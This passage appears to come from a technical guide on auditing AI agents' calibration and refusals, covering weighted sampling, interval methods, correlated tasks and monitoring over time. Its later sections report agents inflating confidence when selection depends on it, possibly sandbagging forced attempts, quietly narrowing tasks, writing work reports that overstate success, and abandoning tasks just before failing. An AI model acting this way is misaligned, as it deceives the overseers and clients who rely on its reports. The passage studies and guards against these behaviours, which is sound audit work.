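An auditor can sample the tasks of greatest interest more heavily, provided they weight the results to correct for it. For example, tasks near the threshold could have a 20% chance of being drawn and the rest a 5% chance. Each result from near the threshold would then count as five tasks, and each of the others as twenty.

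The auditor can also use stated confidence to correct for an unrepresentative draw. Suppose the agent succeeds on 0.45 of the 60 forced tasks, and its mean confidence is 0.38 on those tasks but 0.35 on all 600 declined tasks. The forced tasks were probably a little easier than the rest. With the agent's confidence as the prediction, Choe and colleagues' formula gives an estimated success rate on declined tasks of 0.35 + (0.45 − 0.38) = 0.42. Because the auditor knows the drawing probabilities, this estimate is right on average even if the agent's confidence is poor. But if confidence barely predicts success, the correction adds noise. Multiplying the 0.03 difference by the estimated slope of success on confidence among declined tasks reduces this problem.

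### Small samples

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using normal-approximation intervals like those above with fewer than a few hundred results. The choice of method makes little difference with 27 successes in 60. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate in small samples, puts the success rate on declined tasks between 0.33 and 0.58, while the normal formula gives 0.32 to 0.58. The difference is large when nearly all the results are the same. If none of the 60 forced attempts had succeeded, the normal formula would give a standard error of zero, while an exact 95% interval would run from 0 to 0.06.

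Expected calibration error (ECE) is biased upward, which would distort the comparison between the 400 accepted tasks and the 60 forced attempts at declined tasks. If a perfectly calibrated agent succeeded on about 85% of the accepted tasks and 35% of the declined ones, and the auditor sorted each group into five equal bins, measured ECE would average about 0.03 on the accepted tasks and 0.11 on the declined ones.

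*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found that bins containing equal numbers of cases produce less bias than bins of equal width. It recommends two estimators. One subtracts an estimate of the bias from each bin. The other uses the largest number of equal-count bins for which the success rate still rises from each bin to the next.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids bins. It fits a recalibration curve on part of the data, then uses the rest to test whether the curve is right about the direction of the agent's errors. If the curve shows that the agent is overconfident at a held-out task's confidence level, the task's score is the stated confidence minus the result. If it shows underconfidence, the score is the result minus the confidence. The expected average of these scores never exceeds the true calibration error. The scores can also be averaged separately for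 tasks where the curve found overconfidence and tasks where it found underconfidence.

This method's estimates tend to be too low, especially when there are too few tasks to fit a good curve. Comparing 400 accepted tasks with 60 forced attempts is therefore still biased, but in the opposite direction. The signed gap has neither bias, so it should be the audit's main result.

### Related tasks

The interval in the worked audit assumes that task outcomes are independent. Repair jobs in the same codebase often succeed or fail together, because one missing tool or confusing convention can affect them all. In tests of Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage.

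A common formula converts a number of related tasks into the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of tasks, m is the average number in each related group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) applied this formula to a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation was about 0.9, so the benchmark was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions.

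Correlations between tasks in one repository are probably lower. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions and found correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 within repositories. However, it measured how well agents' plans, actions and reports matched, not whether the work succeeded. Suppose the 1,000 tasks come from 20 repositories, with 20 accepted tasks and three forced attempts in each, and the correlation is 0.15. The 400 accepted tasks are then worth about 104 independent ones, and the 60 forced attempts about 46. The interval for the selection effect widens from 0.04–0.20 to about 0.02–0.22.

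That calculation is slightly too cautious, because a difficult repository lowers the success rate on both accepted and declined tasks, and part of that effect cancels when the auditor subtracts one gap from the other. To account for this, the auditor can recalculate the selection effect many times on random samples of whole repositories, drawn with replacement, and take the middle 95% of the results.

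Forced attempts should also cover the different kinds of task in the pool. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Wei-Jung Huang (2026) replayed published benchmark results to see how many tasks an evaluator needed to reach the full benchmark's conclusion about two agents. The sample had to include every task group roughly in proportion and leave no more than a quarter of the comparisons undecided. On AppWorld, a test of agents that use apps, 15% of the tasks were enough, while SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, required 90%. Huang was studying which of two agents was better, so these percentages don't carry over to calibration, but they suggest that no fixed share of tasks is enough for every audit.

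Huang also warns that a rule for deciding early can appear accurate because it leaves the hard comparisons undecided. An auditor can make a similar mistake by discarding incomplete forced attempts. Suppose 27 of the 60 attempts succeed, 23 fail and 10 run out of time. Dropping the 10 raises the success rate from 45% to 54%. If time-outs count as failures on accepted tasks, they should count as failures here too.

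### Thresholds tuned on the audit data

An auditor who uses the results to choose a better threshold cannot use the same results to show how well that threshold works. Suppose the auditor estimates the gap on accepted tasks at ten different thresholds, the true gap is 0.10 at all of them, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.04. The smallest estimate will average about 0.04, so choosing its threshold would seem to remove more than half of the agent's overconfidence even though the true gap is still 0.10. In practice, estimates at nearby thresholds share many tasks, so the bias would be smaller.

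This is the winner's curse again, but now the auditor does the selecting. Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, address the same problem for a person who chooses how cautious a decision rule should be after seeing the estimated risks. They recalculate the risk on data that were not used to make the choice. An agent's auditor can do the same by splitting the tasks at random, choosing a threshold on one half and reporting the gap on the other. This doubles the number of forced attempts needed for a given precision.

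### When the agent behaves differently

An agent may state higher confidence when its answer affects whether it is selected, as agents did in the experiment by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues. An audit that asks for confidence when nothing depends on the answer could therefore miss much of the agent's overconfidence in actual use. The auditor should collect confidence under working conditions and repeat the audit if the incentives change. Payment rules that reward honest reports can reduce this overconfidence.

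The agent could also put less effort into forced attempts than into tasks it chose. No published study appears to have measured this in AI agents. If it happens, declined tasks will look harder than they are, the calibration slope will look steeper, and the audit will underestimate the selection effect. In the worked example, if low effort reduced success on forced attempts from 55% to 45%, the true selection effect would be 0.18, not 0.12.

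Starting each forced attempt in a new session, with no record of the earlier refusal, should help. The auditor can also check the process by running some accepted tasks through it. Suppose the agent completes 39 of 60 accepted tasks (65%) in the sandbox, compared with 75% in ordinary work. Less effort, a missing tool or some other feature of the forced attempts may be lowering its success rate, and may be making the result on declined tasks too low as well. But with 60 tasks, the sandbox rate has a margin of error of 12 points, so this check can detect only large differences.

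### Agents that narrow the task

After accepting a task, an agent may do an easier version of it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) studies agents that consider a design that meets a requirement but choose one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. In its main example, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash had to extend a Python library that converts data into structured objects. The agent wanted to keep an error that the task had not asked it to keep, so it chose a design that could overwrite correctly converted data.

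The agent's report may not mention the change. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified false or misleading claims in such reports and found that 69.3% overstated the task's success. The most common kind overstated how complete the work was. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to a new branch and reported "Done", but the requested change was tracked on a different branch.

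A reader may be unlikely to spot such problems from the agent's report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a coding agent's final report referred to only about one in eleven of its actions, whether or not a person later had to correct the work. As the work departed further from the original plan, reports also resembled the plan more, relative to how much they resembled what the agent had done. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) adds that an agent may answer questions about its work but leave out of its report the events that would have led a supervisor to ask them.

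Graders should therefore check the work itself against the task as it stood when the agent stated its confidence. Suppose that in the worked audit, the agent had done only part of what was originally requested on 40 of the 300 accepted tasks marked as complete. The success rate on accepted tasks would fall to 65%, the gap would double to 0.20, and the selection effect would rise to 0.18. An audit that graded the forced attempts strictly but relied on the agent's own reports for accepted work would have missed a third of the selection effect.

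Narrowing a task can also be legitimate, such as when a client agrees to a smaller task after the agent explains a problem. The auditor should then record a new confidence for the revised task and report it separately, because the original estimate was for different work.

### Agents that find their own tasks

When an agent that searches for work overlooks a task, it produces no refusal to count, as the Microsoft study of office agents showed, so the auditor needs a list of tasks from another source. Reviewers could read a random sample of the same email and files and list every task they find, without seeing the agent's list. If the reviewers find 40 tasks and the agent listed 30 of those, it noticed about 75%, assuming the reviewers missed few tasks.

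The auditor can then show the agent the ten tasks it missed, ask for its confidence and have it attempt them. The attempts show whether the agent could have done the work, but the confidence is hypothetical, since the agent would never have stated it without being shown the tasks. The auditor should keep these results separate from those for tasks the agent considered and declined, because a different threshold would recover only the declined tasks, and the agent would have to search better to find the ones it missed.

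### Monitoring over time

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at the data. If an auditor checks a perfectly calibrated agent after each of ten equal batches of tasks, and raises an alarm the first time the interval excludes zero, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. With twenty checks it is about 25%, and it keeps rising as checks are added.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The auditor can therefore check as often as they like and stop at any time. Choe and colleagues give a version for the counterfactual score that is approximate but becomes accurate as the sample grows. Its intervals are wider than ordinary ones by a factor that grows slowly with the number of cases.

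For the gap on accepted tasks, a simpler test works like a series of bets against the agent's confidence. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and, after each accepted task, multiplies it by

1 + 0.5 × (stated confidence − result)

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. At a stated confidence of 0.85, a success multiplies the score by 0.925 and a failure multiplies it by 1.425. If the agent's chance of success is never below its stated confidence, given its results so far, the score will not tend to rise, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can look after every task and raise an alarm at 20. The agent in the worked audit, which states 0.85 and succeeds 75% of the time, would typically trigger the alarm after about 100 accepted tasks.

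This test needs no forced attempts, so a customer could run it with ordinary records. It can't detect a change in the selection effect. Detecting one requires forcing attempts regularly, for example on a random 10% of the tasks the agent refuses each week. These regular attempts would also show whether the agent has begun to decline work it could do.

The confidence sequence in Choe and colleagues' paper assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. A new model version, new instructions or a new client can break this assumption. The auditor should start a new sequence after each change instead of averaging the results from before and after it.

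### Recalibrating on accepted tasks

If a customer only wants to know how far to trust an agent on the work it accepts, the audit doesn't need forced attempts. The outcomes of accepted tasks are enough to correct the agent's confidence on those tasks. In the worked audit, subtracting 0.10 from every estimate would remove the average gap.

That correction applies only to the agent's current threshold. Suppose the agent accepts tasks it rates at 0.75 or more, and the 1,000 tasks divide as follows.

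| Stated confidence | Tasks | Success rate | Confidence after subtracting 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.275 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.175 |

If the agent raises its threshold and accepts only the tasks in the top row, its corrected confidence will be five points too high. If it lowers the threshold to 0.50, its corrected confidence will average five points too low, at 63% against a success rate of 68%. For a similar reason, Zollo and colleagues train their selectors to reach an exact coverage.

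A separate correction for each confidence level is more durable, because it would still be right if the agent raised its threshold, provided the agent chose tasks by confidence alone. If the agent lowered its threshold, it would take on tasks at confidence levels where it has no record, and only forced attempts can supply that record. If about 20 of the 60 forced attempts were on tasks rated at 0.50, the correction for that group would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

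Recalibration can also accidentally change which tasks an agent accepts. Suppose an agent accepts tasks it rates above 0.6, and a developer subtracts 0.10 from its estimates before it decides. The agent will now decline tasks it would have rated between 0.6 and 0.7, so the correction no longer matches the tasks it accepts. The developer can avoid this by lowering the threshold to 0.5, or by applying the correction only to the number shown to the customer.

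### Detecting misused refusals

A vendor can use refusals to protect a system's record. Choe and colleagues cite a US government investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and describe 16 incidents in which the system returned control to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. They argue that these handovers artificially improved Autopilot's safety figures. An agent could similarly abandon a task just before failing it. An audit that counts abandoned tasks as accepted would remove any benefit from doing this.

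Choe and colleagues propose that regulators require vendors to reveal what their system would have done in a minimum share of the cases it declines. The vendor and the evaluator would agree on that share in advance. Separate access to the underlying model would not be enough, because evaluators also need to know how it performs on the cases the deployed system rejects. For an agent, the equivalent is a contract that lets the auditor make the agent attempt a random share of the tasks it refuses.

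Success on a forced attempt is not in itself evidence of misuse. In the worked audit, 45% of the forced attempts succeeded, but if a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the agent was right on average to decline those tasks. It would be more suspicious if the agent declined 50 tasks that it had rated above 0.8 and then completed 40 of them when forced. Its confidence would have been about right, so something other than low confidence must have caused the refusals. The cause might be a low reward or a missing permission, and a log of the agent's stated reasons would help the auditor start looking.

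A single score for refusals can reward the wrong behaviour, depending on what the buyer needs. Choe and colleagues compare two classifiers that each answer 60 of 100 cases. A would have been right on 80% of the cases it declined, and B on 60%. Their counterfactual scores, which include the declined cases, are 0.90 and 0.80, so A is better for a buyer who may have to rely on it for every case. In 2017, Condessa and colleagues proposed a measure that instead gives credit for declining cases the classifier would have got wrong. It ranks B higher, by 0.72 to 0.66, even though B is less accurate on both the cases it answers and those it declines. A vendor paid according to this measure could improve its score by making the system worse at the tasks it refuses.
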